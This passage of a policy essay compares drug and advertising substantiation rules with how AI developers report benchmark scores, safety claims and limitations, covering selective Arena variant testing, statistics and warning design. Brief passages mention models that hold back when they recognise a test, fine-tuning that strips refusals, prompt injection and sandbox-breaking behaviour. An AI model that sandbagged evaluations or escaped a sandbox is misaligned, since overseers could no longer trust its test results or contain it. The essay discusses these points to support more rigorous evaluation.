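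The FDA's definition of intended use could lead to a different result, because the agency may infer intent when a company knows that people use its product for an unadvertised purpose. Under a stricter earlier version, a manufacturer that knew of another use could have to provide labeling for it, according to FDA Law Blog's *The 6-Year Saga Finally Ends*. The 2021 revision replaced this with an exception under which the FDA will not infer a new use for an approved drug solely because the company knows that health care providers prescribe it for that use. *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), the matching rule for medical devices, has almost the same wording. The coding model would not qualify for the exception, since no agency has approved it and the people using it for medicine are mostly patients. If the rule were copied word for word, it could therefore make the developer responsible for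 a medical use it never promoted.

That would probably go too far, because the developer of a popular model knows of thousands of uses. The drug law's rule on omissions suggests a more limited duty. If people customarily ask the model medical questions, the developer would have to disclose important facts about the consequences, such as that the model often gets doses wrong, but would not have to prove that its answers are good. A standard line telling users to see a doctor might not be enough, particularly if the developer's other material invited questions about health. A rule tied to claimed uses can work in this case, but only if developers must also disclose the known risks of common uses.

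### Open weights that others fine-tune

When a developer releases a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, anyone can download and modify the model. A second company might fine-tune it, or train it further, on clinical notes and then sell it to hospitals. Under drug law (21 CFR 201.128), a distributor or seller who intends a product for different uses than its supplier did must provide adequate labeling for the new uses. A similar rule for AI would make the second company responsible for the medical claims and leave the original developer responsible for its own. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (2025) interprets US and EU device law similarly, concluding that a general-purpose model is not automatically a medical device but a version fine-tuned for medicine might be.

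The second company may find this duty hard to meet because, as Wang and colleagues point out, it can fine-tune a model without knowing how the original developer built it. Device rules cover the whole development process, and the original developer most likely did not follow them. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* finds another conflict in EU law, which expects the provider to define and estimate a device's risks even though a fine-tuned model keeps its general capabilities.

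A rule about claims would demand less than medical device law. A company that further trains another developer's model could support a claim that the model summarizes clinical notes accurately by testing the finished model on clinical notes, regardless of how the original was trained. A claim that the model is safe would be harder to support. The company could not simply repeat the original developer's safety results, because further training may have changed the behavior those tests measured.

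The original developer may truthfully write that its model refuses to help users build weapons, but people customarily modify open weights, and fine-tuning can weaken those refusals. Under a rule like the one for drugs, the developer would have to disclose that risk. The hardest case is a fine-tuned model that someone uploads without any description. A regulator might infer a medical purpose from its training on patient records, but would have no claim to check and might not be able to find the person responsible.

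## What evidence a performance claim would need

US law requires sellers to have evidence for factual claims about their products, but the amount required varies widely. To get a drug approved, a company needs substantial evidence, which in practice means controlled clinical trials. To promote an approved drug using findings that aren't on its label, the company may rely on weaker studies if they are sound and it describes them fairly. Sellers of most other products, including AI models, need only a reasonable basis for a claim, and how much evidence that requires depends on the claim.

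### Substantial evidence

In 1962, Congress defined substantial evidence for a drug as adequate and well-controlled investigations by qualified experts, from which such experts could "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug has the effect the company claims under the conditions in its labeling. The D.C. Circuit (1972), a federal appeals court, quoted this definition when a company complained that the FDA had rejected five of its studies.

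According to the Code of Federal Regulations' *Adequate and well-controlled studies*, a trial is meant to distinguish a drug's effect from other influences, such as natural changes in the disease, the placebo effect and biased observation. Patients often improve without treatment, so the company must compare those who took the drug with a control group. Doctors may see improvement where they hope for it, so trials are usually blinded, meaning that neither doctors nor patients know who is taking what. The company must also decide in advance which outcome will count and how it will analyze the results. Otherwise, a company that measured 20 unrelated outcomes of a useless drug would have about a 64 percent chance of finding at least one that looked statistically significant.

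For decades the FDA normally expected two such trials. In June 2026 it issued a revised draft of its guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, which explains how a company can rely on one rigorous trial plus confirmatory evidence. The law firm Arnold & Porter, in *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026), interprets the draft as making this former exception the agency's default.

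### Sound evidence for claims beyond the label

An approved label does not cover everything a company knows about its drug. It may not mention, for example, how soon an antidepressant starts to work. The FDA's nonbinding guidance (2018) says companies can support such claims in promotional material with evidence that would not be enough for approval, as long as the claims are consistent with the label and the evidence is "scientifically appropriate and statistically sound".

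The guidance is stricter than that phrase suggests. If a study can't support a claim, adding a disclaimer doesn't make the claim acceptable. If a company reports an unplanned analysis, it should warn that the result may be due to chance and leave out the p-values, because they would make the analysis seem more rigorous than it was. If a study measured two outcomes and the drug failed on one, the company should say so prominently.

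One of the FDA's examples of misleading advertising could almost describe a table of benchmark scores. Drug A and Drug B both beat a placebo in the same asthma trial, and Drug A beat it by more. Drug A's maker then advertises it as superior to Drug B. The FDA considers this misleading because the trial wasn't designed to compare the two drugs. The cybersecurity scores that Anthropic prints side by side for Fable 5.2 come from different tasks, whereas the two drugs were at least tested in the same trial.

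The FDA can be lenient here because the drug has already passed the stricter test for the same use. AI models have passed no such test, and a developer's headline claim is usually about the model's main function. The closest counterpart to that claim in drug law is the indication, for which the FDA requires substantial evidence.

### Reasonable basis and the pomegranate juice case

Unless an advertisement implies a particular level of support, the FTC decides what counts as a reasonable basis by weighing several factors. They come from a 1972 case against the drug company Pfizer over a nonprescription treatment for minor burns and sunburn:

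- the type of product
- the type of claim
- the benefit of a truthful claim
- how easily the seller could develop the evidence
- the consequences of a false claim
- how much evidence experts in the field would consider reasonable

The fourth factor, the cost of producing evidence, mostly favors asking for more evidence from AI developers, because rerunning a benchmark is far cheaper than running a clinical trial. The fifth, the consequences of a false claim, varies widely. A false claim about writing birthday poems matters much less than one about checking drug interactions.

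*POM Wonderful LLC, et al v. FTC* (Srinivasan, 2015) is the leading modern case on when advertisers need clinical trials. POM Wonderful had advertised its pomegranate juice and supplements as able to treat or prevent heart disease, prostate cancer and erectile dysfunction. The appeals court upheld most of the FTC's order against the company.

POM had paid for more than a hundred studies but publicized the results selectively. In a study of 19 patients, those who drank the juice had up to a 30 percent reduction in the thickness of an artery wall. Two larger randomized trials, with 73 and 289 patients, found no significant difference. POM still spent $1 million in 2008 and 2009 on a campaign that promoted the small study and did not mention the other two. In its erectile dysfunction study, the juice had no detectable effect on a validated 15-question scale (p = 0.72), but its effect on a single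 unvalidated question was nearly significant (p = 0.058). POM's press release named both measures but gave only the result for the single question.

The FTC distinguishes between claims that a product works and establishment claims, in which an advertiser states or implies that science has shown the product works. An advertiser who makes an establishment claim in vague terms, such as "medically proven", must have enough evidence to satisfy the relevant scientific community. Launch posts for AI models that include tables of scores would often make establishment claims. Calling results "preliminary" or "promising" did not help the juice company POM Wonderful, because it otherwise described them in glowing terms.

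The court agreed that POM needed at least one randomized controlled trial before claiming that its products treat or prevent a disease, since experts would require one to show cause and effect. But it rejected the FTC's blanket demand for two, on free-speech grounds. When POM complained that trials were too expensive, Srinivasan answered that a company that couldn't afford one could make a more modest claim and state the limits of its evidence. He also noted that the FTC had demanded two trials from companies claiming that one painkiller works better than another, because pain is subjective and comparing two treatments adds to the difficulty. The same reasoning is relevant to claims that people prefer one model's answers to another's.

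If the decision were applied to AI, a reported score such as "The model scored 80 percent" would need a properly run test, not a randomized trial. "The model doubles programmers' output" is a claim about cause and effect, so by the court's reasoning it would probably need a comparison of programmers working with and without the model.

### From drug trials to AI tests

Most features of a good trial have a counterpart in AI evaluation.

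| In a drug trial | In a test of an AI model | How a score can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The company tests the product it intends to sell | The developer tests the version customers will get, with the same filters | The score belongs to a special version |
| Patients take a set dose | The model gets a set amount of computing effort per question | The developer prints a high-effort score beside a low-effort price |
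| Both groups get the same other care | Both models get equivalent prompts and tools, such as web search | One model gets a carefully tuned prompt and its rival a plain one |
| Researchers choose patients by fixed criteria | The questions are new to the model | The model saw the answers in training (contamination) |
| A control group takes a placebo or a rival drug | One tester runs a current rival under the same conditions | The comparison uses an old rival, or a score from another test setup |
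| The company names the main outcome in advance | The developer decides in advance how many attempts count | The best of ten attempts looks like a typical result |
| Doctors and patients do not know who takes the drug | Human or AI graders do not know which model wrote an answer | A grader favors a familiar style or its own developer's model |
| A statistical plan sets the sample size and analysis | The developer reports the number of questions, the margin of error and the variants tried | Luck looks like progress |

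AI tests are in some respects easier to run well than drug trials. A tester can give every question to both models, whereas a patient can't take the drug and the placebo at the same time. Repeating the whole test is also usually cheap. Contamination is harder to deal with, because outsiders generally can't see the training data.

Benchmarks are easy to repeat, which makes failures easier to hide. A drug company must notify the FDA before it first tests a new drug on people, and must register most later trials in a public database, so there is a record of an unsuccessful trial even if nobody publishes the results. An AI developer can run a benchmark 30 times in a week and publish one result, and no outsider would know about the other 29.

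### Llama 4 and the leaderboard

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard that rates models by votes from people who type a question, read answers from two anonymous models and choose the better one. In April 2025 Meta launched the model Llama 4 Maverick. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison quotes the announcement in *llama 4*. In it, Meta credited "an experimental chat version" with a rating of 1417. This version reached second place, according to *Llama’s Mixture of Vision-Language Experts*, but it was not the model that people could download.

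In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), the site's operator responded that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the tested version to appeal to human voters. The operator then rated the released version below several models that had been available for months. Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings* includes a user's post that put it in 32nd place. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found a rival company, but had worked at Meta for more than a decade.

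Meta's announcement included the word "experimental". But under the FTC's approach, a reader could reasonably assume that a rating in a downloadable model's announcement describes that model, and that one word would probably not correct the assumption.

Weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reported that Meta had tested 27 private variants on the site before the Llama 4 launch, and that Google had tested ten in the first three months of the year. Meta's total was 43 when a separate leaderboard for models that interpret images was included. Developers did not have to publish the ratings of variants they chose not to release. Singh and colleagues pointed out that the highest of several noisy ratings will, on average, exceed the true rating of the model that received it.

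The researchers and the site's operator, now called Arena, disagreed about the size of this effect. One passage of the paper gives a simulated gain of about 100 points from ten variants, and another gives about 50 points from 20. On the site's scale, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64 percent of the votes between them. Arena replied that the simulation depended on a spread of ratings that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. It estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which corresponds to a win rate of about 52 percent. Arena's case seems stronger, since the two simulated figures are hard to reconcile and neither comes from real variants.

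The researchers also entered the same model twice under different names. It received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between the two entries. Arena answered that the margins of error overlapped, so the ratings did not really differ. That is correct, but a developer could still gain four places by entering a model twice and publishing the better result. Two different variants of another model were 38 points and nine places apart.

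Arena's main defense was that it keeps collecting votes after a release, and votes cast after the developer has chosen a variant are free of this bias. New votes are the right statistical remedy, but they come too late for a launch post, because the developer quotes the rating when there are fewest of them. Arena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants in parallel, it would mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes arrived. Willison objected that an earlier reply had ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and quietly withdraw all but the best.

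Both parties had something at stake. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company with models on the leaderboard, and began the study after noticing that the site showed voters one of those models less often than rivals' models. Arena was defending its own product. Singh and colleagues had no access to the final ratings of Meta's private variants, so no outsider has shown how much of the 1417 rating was luck. They did establish that readers could not tell from the public rating how many variants Meta had tried.

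### A two-point lead on 500 questions

Suppose a developer reports that its new model answered 80 percent of 500 questions correctly and a rival answered 78 percent. A different set of 500 questions would have produced slightly different scores. The standard error measures how far a score typically differs from the true value because of this chance variation. It is √(0.80 × 0.20 ÷ 500), or about 1.8 percentage points, for the new model and about 1.9 for the rival. If the two models answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference is √(1.8² + 1.9²), or about 2.6 points.

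The lead is therefore smaller than its standard error. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 points behind the rival to 7 points ahead, and two equally good models would differ by 2 points or more in about 44 percent of such comparisons. The developer would need roughly 3,200 questions per model for a 2-point lead to be statistically significant by the usual test.

A developer can measure a lead more precisely by giving both models the same questions and counting those that only one model answered correctly. Suppose that on a 500-question test, the new model alone was right on 30 questions and the rival alone on 20. The new model leads by 2 points, but the standard error is about 1.4 points, which is too large for the lead to be statistically significant. If the counts were 15 and 5, the same lead would just reach significance. The models' overall scores could be identical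 in both cases, so a reader cannot tell from the scores alone whether the lead is real.

Suppose the developer had tried 27 equally good variants, each on its own sample of 500 questions, and published the best score. The highest of 27 random draws from a normal distribution is on average about two standard deviations above the mean. With a standard error of 1.8 points, the best variant's published score would exceed its true score by about 3.6 points on average. A published score of 80 percent would then suggest a true score of about 76 percent, below the rival's 78, so the developer's model would probably be the weaker one despite its higher published score.

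Real variants differ in quality, so testing many of them also helps a developer find a better one. Variants are usually tested on the same questions, which reduces the bias from picking the highest scorer. The bias disappears if the developer picks a variant using one set of questions and reports its score on another.

Since a disclaimer cannot rescue a claim that the evidence doesn't support, the developer would have to drop the word "leads" as well as add details. Something like this would do:

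> Model A scored 80% and Model B 78% on 500 questions, a difference that could be due to chance (95% interval: −3 to +7 points). We ran the released version of each model once on each question, with the same prompt, tools and effort limit, and marked the answers against a key. We chose A from 27 variants using a separate set of questions. The test questions were public before we trained A.

That is about 65 words, short enough for a note directly beneath a table. Most of it would be the same for every row, so a developer reporting 14 benchmarks could state the common conditions once and list only the exceptions. Developers would probably most like to leave out the last sentence, because it gives readers a reason to discount the score without indicating by how much.

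### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

Buyers may learn little of what they want to know from a score, even if it is accurate. Medicine has the same problem with surrogate endpoints, measurements that stand in for the outcomes patients care about. POM used artery measurements as a surrogate for heart disease. For prostate cancer, it used the time a blood marker takes to double. That time often lengthens after surgery or radiation, whether or not the patient drinks juice.

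In the mid-1980s the FDA approved two drugs, encainide and flecainide, on evidence that they suppressed irregular heartbeats. Heart attack survivors with such heartbeats are more likely to die suddenly, and many doctors prescribed the drugs hoping to prevent those deaths, which made suppression a surrogate for survival. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial tested whether the drugs prevented deaths in patients whose irregular heartbeats they had already suppressed. After an average of ten months, 63 of 755 patients on the drugs had died, compared with 26 of 743 on a placebo. The drugs more than doubled the death rate even though they had improved the surrogate in every patient.

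A benchmark is a surrogate whenever a developer uses it to suggest that a model will be useful at work. There is evidence that a benchmark score can rise without a similar gain in usefulness. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training data from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, an automated benchmark built from the same kind of questions, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent. The model improved little on other tasks. Arena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed questions and uses an AI judge, so the result is not evidence about human votes. If Arena is right, that is another reason not to assume that a gain on one test means a gain on another.

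These are all comparisons between tests. The best-known experiment on actual work is a randomized trial that METR ran in early 2025 with 16 experienced programmers, who did 246 tasks on software projects they knew well. When METR allowed them to use AI tools, they took 19 percent longer, although they believed afterward that the tools had made them about 20 percent faster. The models they used had impressive scores on coding benchmarks at the time. Much better models have since replaced them, so the trial doesn't show how much AI helps or slows programmers today, but it is still a good reason to distrust both benchmark scores and customers' impressions as measures of time saved.

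The FDA accepts some surrogate measures that researchers have shown to predict real benefit. Under its accelerated approval program, it can also accept one that is only reasonably likely to predict benefit, on condition that the company studies the real outcome later. A rule for AI could similarly let developers report a benchmark score without further proof, but require evidence that the benchmark predicts performance at work before they use the score to claim that a model is better for accountants or programmers. That evidence might come from checking, over several generations of models, whether higher scores went with fewer errors or faster work. These checks would take longer than running a benchmark, and requiring them for every new model would be impractical given how often developers release them. It would be more realistic to validate the benchmark once and recheck it occasionally.

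### Claims that a model is safe or lacks an ability

A model that writes a working cyberattack once has proved that it can, but a hundred failures would not prove that it can't, because a better prompt, more computation or further training might have produced a success. A developer's claim that its model cannot do something dangerous therefore needs a different kind of evidence from a claim about what the model does well.

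Drug law also sets different standards for effectiveness and safety. Companies must show effectiveness by substantial evidence. For safety, the U.S. Code's *New drugs* requires "adequate tests by all methods reasonably applicable", which emphasizes how thoroughly the company has looked for problems. Under such a standard, an AI developer would have to try the methods that a determined user could be expected to try, including giving the model tools, allowing it many attempts and, if the developer plans to release the weights, training it further to remove its refusals.

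A search for a dangerous ability should also be able to find it. In the FDA's asthma example, the researchers included Drug B, which was already known to work, to check that the trial could detect a working drug. AI testers can similarly run their test on a model that has the dangerous ability. If the test misses the ability there, a negative result for the new model means very little. A negative result would also mean less if the new model recognized that it was being tested and held back.

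Claims that bad behavior is rare are more useful when they include the number of tests. If 500 independent attempts produce no dangerous answer, the true rate could be as high as about 0.6 percent, using the standard approximation of 3 divided by the number of attempts. At that rate, a model that received a million similar requests might give up to 6,000 dangerous answers. This estimate assumes that the test requests resemble real ones, but people who want dangerous answers will keep changing their requests until something works.

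A developer claiming that a model is "no more dangerous than our previous model" would need a study designed to test that claim. Failing to find a difference does not show that the two models are equally safe, because a small test will miss most differences. Drug researchers use non-inferiority trials, in which they decide beforehand how much worse a new drug can acceptably be, then test enough patients to rule out anything worse. A developer could do the same with the rate of harmful answers.

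The claim "We found no evidence of a dangerous capability" would then become something closer to "Four specialists spent three weeks trying to get the model to do this task with its filters removed. They used methods that had succeeded on another model, and all 200 attempts failed." The new version is less reassuring, but it lets a reader judge how hard the developer looked. Under the Pfizer factors, the developer would have to look hardest where a false claim could do the most damage.

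## Where limitations must appear and whether readers use them

A developer can have good evidence for every sentence in a system card and still put the bad news where few people will find it. Simula made this complaint about Anthropic's June card. Drug law regulates where bad news appears as well as whether it is true, with separate rules for labels and advertisements. The rules are detailed, but the evidence that they help readers is uneven, and it is stronger for short, well-designed summaries than for long lists of risks.

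### The order of a drug label

Until 2006, a US drug label usually opened with the drug's chemistry and how it acts in the body, so doctors had to search for doses and warnings. The FDA's *Requirements on Content and Format of Labeling* (2006) changed the format to make the information easier for doctors to find, read and use. Any boxed warning now comes first. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, the indications and dosing follow, then contraindications (when a patient should not take the drug), warnings and adverse reactions. The clinical studies, the evidence that the drug works, are section 14 of 17. Developers tend to use the opposite order in launch posts for AI models, putting the scores near the top.

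The 2006 rule also added a summary called Highlights. RAPS's *Pharmaceutical Labeling in the US*, a textbook chapter from a society of regulatory professionals, lists 15 elements for it. The first states that the summary is incomplete, another lists recent major changes to the most important sections, and the last gives the date of the last revision. Everything except the boxed warning must fit on half a page, in two columns of 8-point type, though the FDA often waives this limit.

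Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Specific requirements on content and format of labeling* (2012), the FDA can require a boxed warning for serious risks, particularly those that may lead to death or serious injury. It ordinarily needs clinical data, but serious harm in animals can be enough. The version of the warning in the Highlights section of the label can't exceed 20 lines.

### Risks in advertisements

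A drug company has more freedom in an advertisement than on the label, but it must present risks in fair balance with benefits. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Prescription-drug advertisements*, a company breaks this rule if it describes the drug's effectiveness at length without fairly summarizing the side effects and contraindications. It must also give risks and benefits reasonably comparable prominence, taking into account typography, layout, contrast, headlines and white space. Risks don't need as much space as benefits, but a company can't put the benefits in a headline and the risks in gray type at the bottom.

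A launch post that put 14 benchmark scores in a table and every failure in a linked PDF would almost certainly break a fair-balance rule for AI. Anthropic's June post is a harder case, because it discussed misuse at length but left out the failures an ordinary customer was more likely to encounter, such as false statements. The rule would have to specify that risks to the user count separately from risks to the public.

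Television and radio advertisements that name a drug and its use must include a major statement, a spoken summary of the most important side effects and contraindications. In 2007 Congress required companies to present it in a "clear, conspicuous, and neutral manner" and told the FDA to define what that meant. The FDA took until 2023. The rule, FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), sets five standards:

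- The company uses language that ordinary consumers readily understand.
- The audio is at least as easy to follow as the rest of the advertisement, in volume, articulation and pace.
- On television, viewers see the key terms as text while they hear them.
- The size, style, contrast and position of that text make it easy to read.
- No sounds or images likely to interfere with comprehension accompany the statement.

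The FDA's *Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Advertisements* (2023), a guide to the rule for small companies, explains that the agency judges each advertisement by whether viewers are likely to understand the risks, and has not banned upbeat music or amusing drawings outright. The FDA estimated that the rule would cost the industry about $31 million a year, but did not quantify the benefits.

The standard on language would be the most useful for AI documentation. Many buyers would understand "a web page can more easily trick this model into ignoring your instructions" but not "prompt injection robustness declined".

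### The plan to abolish adequate provision

Companies that advertise drugs in print must include a "brief summary" of the risks, which can run to several pages. On TV and radio, they can give only the main risks, known as the "major statement", if they also direct people to the full prescribing information, for example through a website or a toll-free number. This alternative is called "adequate provision". An AI launch post that links to a system card looks similar, except that the drug company must still state the main risks in the advertisement itself.

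In September 2025, after a memorandum from President Trump, the FDA's parent department, Health and Human Services (HHS), announced a plan to abolish adequate provision. HHS called the rule a loophole that the FDA had created in 1997, but Latham & Watkins' *FDA Proposes to Eliminate “Adequate Provision” Standard for DTC Broadcast Advertising* (2026) traces it to 1969. In 1997 the FDA explained how broadcasters could satisfy the rule, which made television advertising practical.

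Despite the law firm's title, the FDA had only listed the proposal on the government's regulatory agenda, with publication due in December 2026. CHC, an industry group, mentions an earlier goal of the first quarter of 2026 in *Plausible Options for a FDA Rulemaking on Rx Adverting*, so the timetable had already slipped. On November 11, Zywicki (2026) described the rule as "still in the early stages" in *FDA’s Back-Door Drug Ad Ban Makes Paternalism Great Again*. Nobody outside the government therefore knew exactly what broadcasters would have to include. The FDA might require the same summary as in print or write a shorter one for broadcast.

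If the FDA requires TV ads to carry the full risk list from print ads, few companies will be able to afford the airtime. Zywicki quotes the FDA's forecast of "a decrease or cessation of product advertising". The administration denies that the change amounts to a ban, according to Axios' *Trump plan could make drug ad safety warnings even longer* (2026). Many who call it a ban, including Latham & Watkins, advise drug companies, but several pages of risks do not fit into a 60-second commercial. The FDA itself once wrote that such lists "would take many minutes to read or scroll down a TV screen", according to AgencyIQ's *In a major shift, FDA unveils ‘crackdown’ on DTC drug advertising*.

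The other objection is that viewers would understand less. *Coming Soon* (Levy and Wasserstein, 2026) quotes earlier FDA advice that print advertisements for consumers should focus on the most important risks "rather than an exhaustive list." That advice should apply even more strongly to television, because viewers can't go back over a broadcast the way readers can reread a page.

HHS supports its plan mostly with evidence that drug advertising does harm. In one study it cites, exposure to commercials for statins, which lower cholesterol, raised low-risk patients' odds of starting one by 16 to 22 percent. This is a reason to want fewer advertisements, but it doesn't show that longer risk lists would inform anyone. Public Citizen, a consumer group, drew the more direct conclusion and asked for a ban in July 2026 because it believes better regulation can't fix the harm, according to Worst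 Pills, Best Pills' *Public Citizen Petitions the FDA To Ban Direct-to-Consumer Advertising of Prescription Drugs*.

AI developers publish mainly on the web, where a short statement of the main risks can link to a full account at no extra cost. They would not have to choose between a 60-second summary and a full account, but they would still have to decide what goes in the short statement, and readers would still have limited patience.

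### Trials of shorter risk information

The FDA tested a shorter major statement before it decided to demand longer ones. It announced the experiment in 2015, in *Disclosure Regarding Additional Risks in Direct-to-Consumer Prescription Drug Television Advertisements*. Betts, Boudewyns and colleagues reported the results in *Serious and Actionable Risks, Plus Disclosure* (2018). They randomly assigned 1,500 adults with depression, insomnia or high cholesterol to versions of a television advertisement for a drug to treat their condition. Some versions had the usual list of risks. Others had only the serious risks and those that a patient could act on, and some added that the drug had other risks.

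People who saw the shorter list remembered more of the risks and recognized more of the benefits. The extra sentence did no harm, and between 63 and 70 percent of people recognized it afterward. They answered questions immediately after watching, so the experiment doesn't show what they would remember at a doctor's appointment a month later. The FDA invited comments on this approach in 2017 in *Content of Risk Information in the Major Statement*, but its current plan moves away from shorter lists.

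Lisa Schwartz, Steven Woloshin and Gilbert Welch tested a bigger change in *Using a Drug Facts Box to Communicate Drug Benefits and Harms* (2009). Their drug facts box is a table comparing people who took a drug with people who didn't, with numbers for both benefits and side effects. In two randomized trials, the control groups received real advertisements, including the dense page of risk information, and the other groups received the same advertisements with the box replacing that page. One trial, with 231 adults, compared two heartburn drugs, and the other, with 219, covered two drugs that prevent heart attacks and strokes.

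| Result | With the box | With the usual page |
|---|---|---|
| Knew that one heartburn drug was much more effective | 70% | 8% |
| Knew that the two heartburn drugs had similar side effects | 80% | 38% |
| Would choose the better heartburn drug if both were free | 68% | 31% |
| Correctly stated how much a statin lowers risk | 72% | 9% |

These effects are very large for a one-page change. In the control group of the second trial, 65 percent of people overestimated the statin's benefit by a factor of ten or more.

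Participants in the trials had agreed to read the material and answer questions about it, unlike most people who see an advertisement. The box contained information about benefits that the usual page lacked, so we can't credit its success to placement or brevity alone. The most reasonable conclusion is that people can use a short table of comparable numbers if they read it. In 2010 Congress told the FDA to consider adding such summaries to labels and advertisements, but the agency has not required them.

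### The antidepressant warning

The boxed warning on antidepressants is the best-known case in which a prominent warning may have done harm. In 2004 the FDA combined 24 trials in children and adolescents and found suicidal thoughts or behavior in about 4 percent of those taking antidepressants and 2 percent of those taking a placebo. Nobody in the trials had died by suicide. The agency ordered a boxed warning on all antidepressants and extended it to young adults in 2007. It wanted doctors to keep treating young patients but watch them more closely.

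In *Intended and Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings* (Health Affairs, 2024), Soumerai, Koppel and colleagues reviewed 11 studies of what happened after the warnings. They found no sign that monitoring had improved. Doctors diagnosed depression less often and prescribed fewer antidepressants, while poisonings with psychiatric drugs and suicides among young people rose. The reviewers concluded that the FDA should reconsider the boxed warning.

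*Changes in Antidepressant Use by Young People and Suicidal Behavior After FDA Warnings and Media Coverage* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2014) is one of the most prominent studies behind this argument. In the second year after the warnings, antidepressant use among adolescents was 31 percent lower than earlier trends predicted, and poisonings with psychiatric drugs were about 22 percent higher. Deaths by suicide had not changed. Lu and colleagues counted these poisonings because their insurance data did not reliably identify suicide attempts.

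Barber, Azrael and Miller argued in *Study Findings on FDA Antidepressant Warnings and Suicide Attempts in Young People* (2014) that such poisonings are a poor measure of suicide attempts, and that other national data showed no increase. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry defended the boxed warning in *Duty to Warn* (2020). They gave more weight to the randomized trials than to comparisons of national trends, and pointed out that antidepressant prescriptions and youth suicides later rose together. These objections also apply to the 2024 review, because it relies on the same kind of evidence. Soumerai and Lu worked on both the review and the 2014 study that Barber, Azrael and Miller criticized, so they were partly assessing their own research.

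The fall in prescriptions is much better established than the rise in suicide. Frightening news stories may have contributed as much to that fall as the boxed warning, which appeared on a document that few patients read. Either way, the FDA did not get the response it wanted, a common problem with its warnings. *Impact of FDA Drug Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 49 studies of FDA warnings about many drugs. When the agency asked doctors to monitor patients more closely, they generally prescribed less of the drug and increased monitoring only modestly and briefly. Warnings about one group of patients often affected other groups too.

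A prominent warning can change behavior, but often crudely. If a coding model's page opened with a warning about unsafe actions, some companies might abandon a useful tool when they only needed to restrict its access to their systems. Others might switch to a worse model whose developer had looked less hard for problems. A warning that included instructions and the same measurement for competing models would make both mistakes less likely.

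### The case against mandatory disclosure

In *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014), the law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider argue that most attempts to help consumers by requiring disclosure fail. For a disclosure to work, lawmakers must choose the right information, companies must present it well, and readers must notice, read, understand and remember it, then use it to make a better decision. If readers fail at any step, the disclosure doesn't help them. It also competes for their attention with many others, from privacy policies to loan documents. Ben-Shahar and Schneider doubt that simpler forms will solve the problem, because shortening the description of a complex choice doesn't make the choice simple. Lawmakers keep requiring disclosures anyway because they seem inexpensive and almost nobody objects to them.

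The argument fits long system cards very well. A customer needs more effort to use a 316-page document about a model that its developer will update within three months than to use almost any drug label. The argument is less convincing against the drug facts box, which helped people complete several of these steps at once, though only under test conditions.

Richard Craswell, another law professor, replied in *Static Versus Dynamic Disclosures* (2013) that a disclosure can work even if most consumers ignore it, because companies may improve a product if they expect a bad figure to reduce sales. Research on food labels provides some support for this. Shangguan, Afshin and colleagues found in *A Meta-Analysis of Food Labeling Effects on Consumer Diet Behaviors and Industry Practices* (2019) that labeling was associated with a 64 percent fall in artificial trans fat in products. Labeling can't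 explain the whole fall, though, because some cities were banning trans fat during the same years.

Restaurant hygiene grades show why apparent successes of disclosure need to be checked. Los Angeles County began posting letter grades in restaurant windows in 1998, and Jin and Leslie estimated in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003) that the grades had cut hospital stays for food poisoning by 20 percent. For years this was a favorite example of successful disclosure. Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader then reexamined it with more data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure Through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019) and found no clear effect of the grades. They traced the apparent benefit to a salmonella outbreak in Southern California that had raised the number of hospital stays before grading began.

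Another reply to Ben-Shahar and Schneider, and probably the best one for AI, is that experts can read disclosures and tell other people what is in them. Simula and Mowshowitz did this with Anthropic's system cards, and professional buyers and journalists can do the same. These readers need a full, well-organized document, so a half-page summary for the public should not replace it. The drug rules provide for both, with Highlights in front of the full prescribing information.

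### What people make of AI labels

There is little research on whether labels help people choose AI models. In *Bridging the Communication Gap*, Fischer, van der Staay and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people, mostly with technical jobs, about labels modeled on the European Union's energy labels for appliances. The sample labels showed how each of two image classification models balanced accuracy against its use of energy and other resources. Participants found the labels easier to understand than research papers, model cards and other formats. One compared the experience to shopping for a washing machine and called the label "Very consumer-friendly, if what it says is true".

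The participants' trust depended partly on who issued the label, and they disagreed about whether developers could certify themselves. Fischer and colleagues also note that earlier experiments on trust labels for AI had mixed results. One found that labels increased users' trust, and another found no evidence that they did. More trust is not necessarily better, since a label on a bad model should reduce it.

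Fischer and colleagues conclude that their study validates AI labels as a valuable tool. Sixteen interviews can show that people like a format, but not that it helps them make better decisions. Five of the participants had worked with at least one of the researchers. A trial like the two for the drug facts box would be a much better test. It would not be difficult to run, since those two trials together needed only 450 people. Researchers could give some buyers a launch post and others the same post with a half-page summary, then ask each to choose a model for a task on which one model is known to be better.

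### A half-page Highlights for Claude Fable 5.2

A summary for an AI model could borrow the main headings from a drug's Highlights. The example below is for Claude Fable 5.2, which shares an underlying model with Mythos 5.2. It covers scientific research, one of the uses Anthropic promotes the model for. The sandbox figures come from Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). A sandbox is a closed environment meant to stop a model from reaching anything outside it.

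| Heading | Entry |
|---|---|
| Product | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic), released November 9, 2026. This summary is incomplete. See the system card. |
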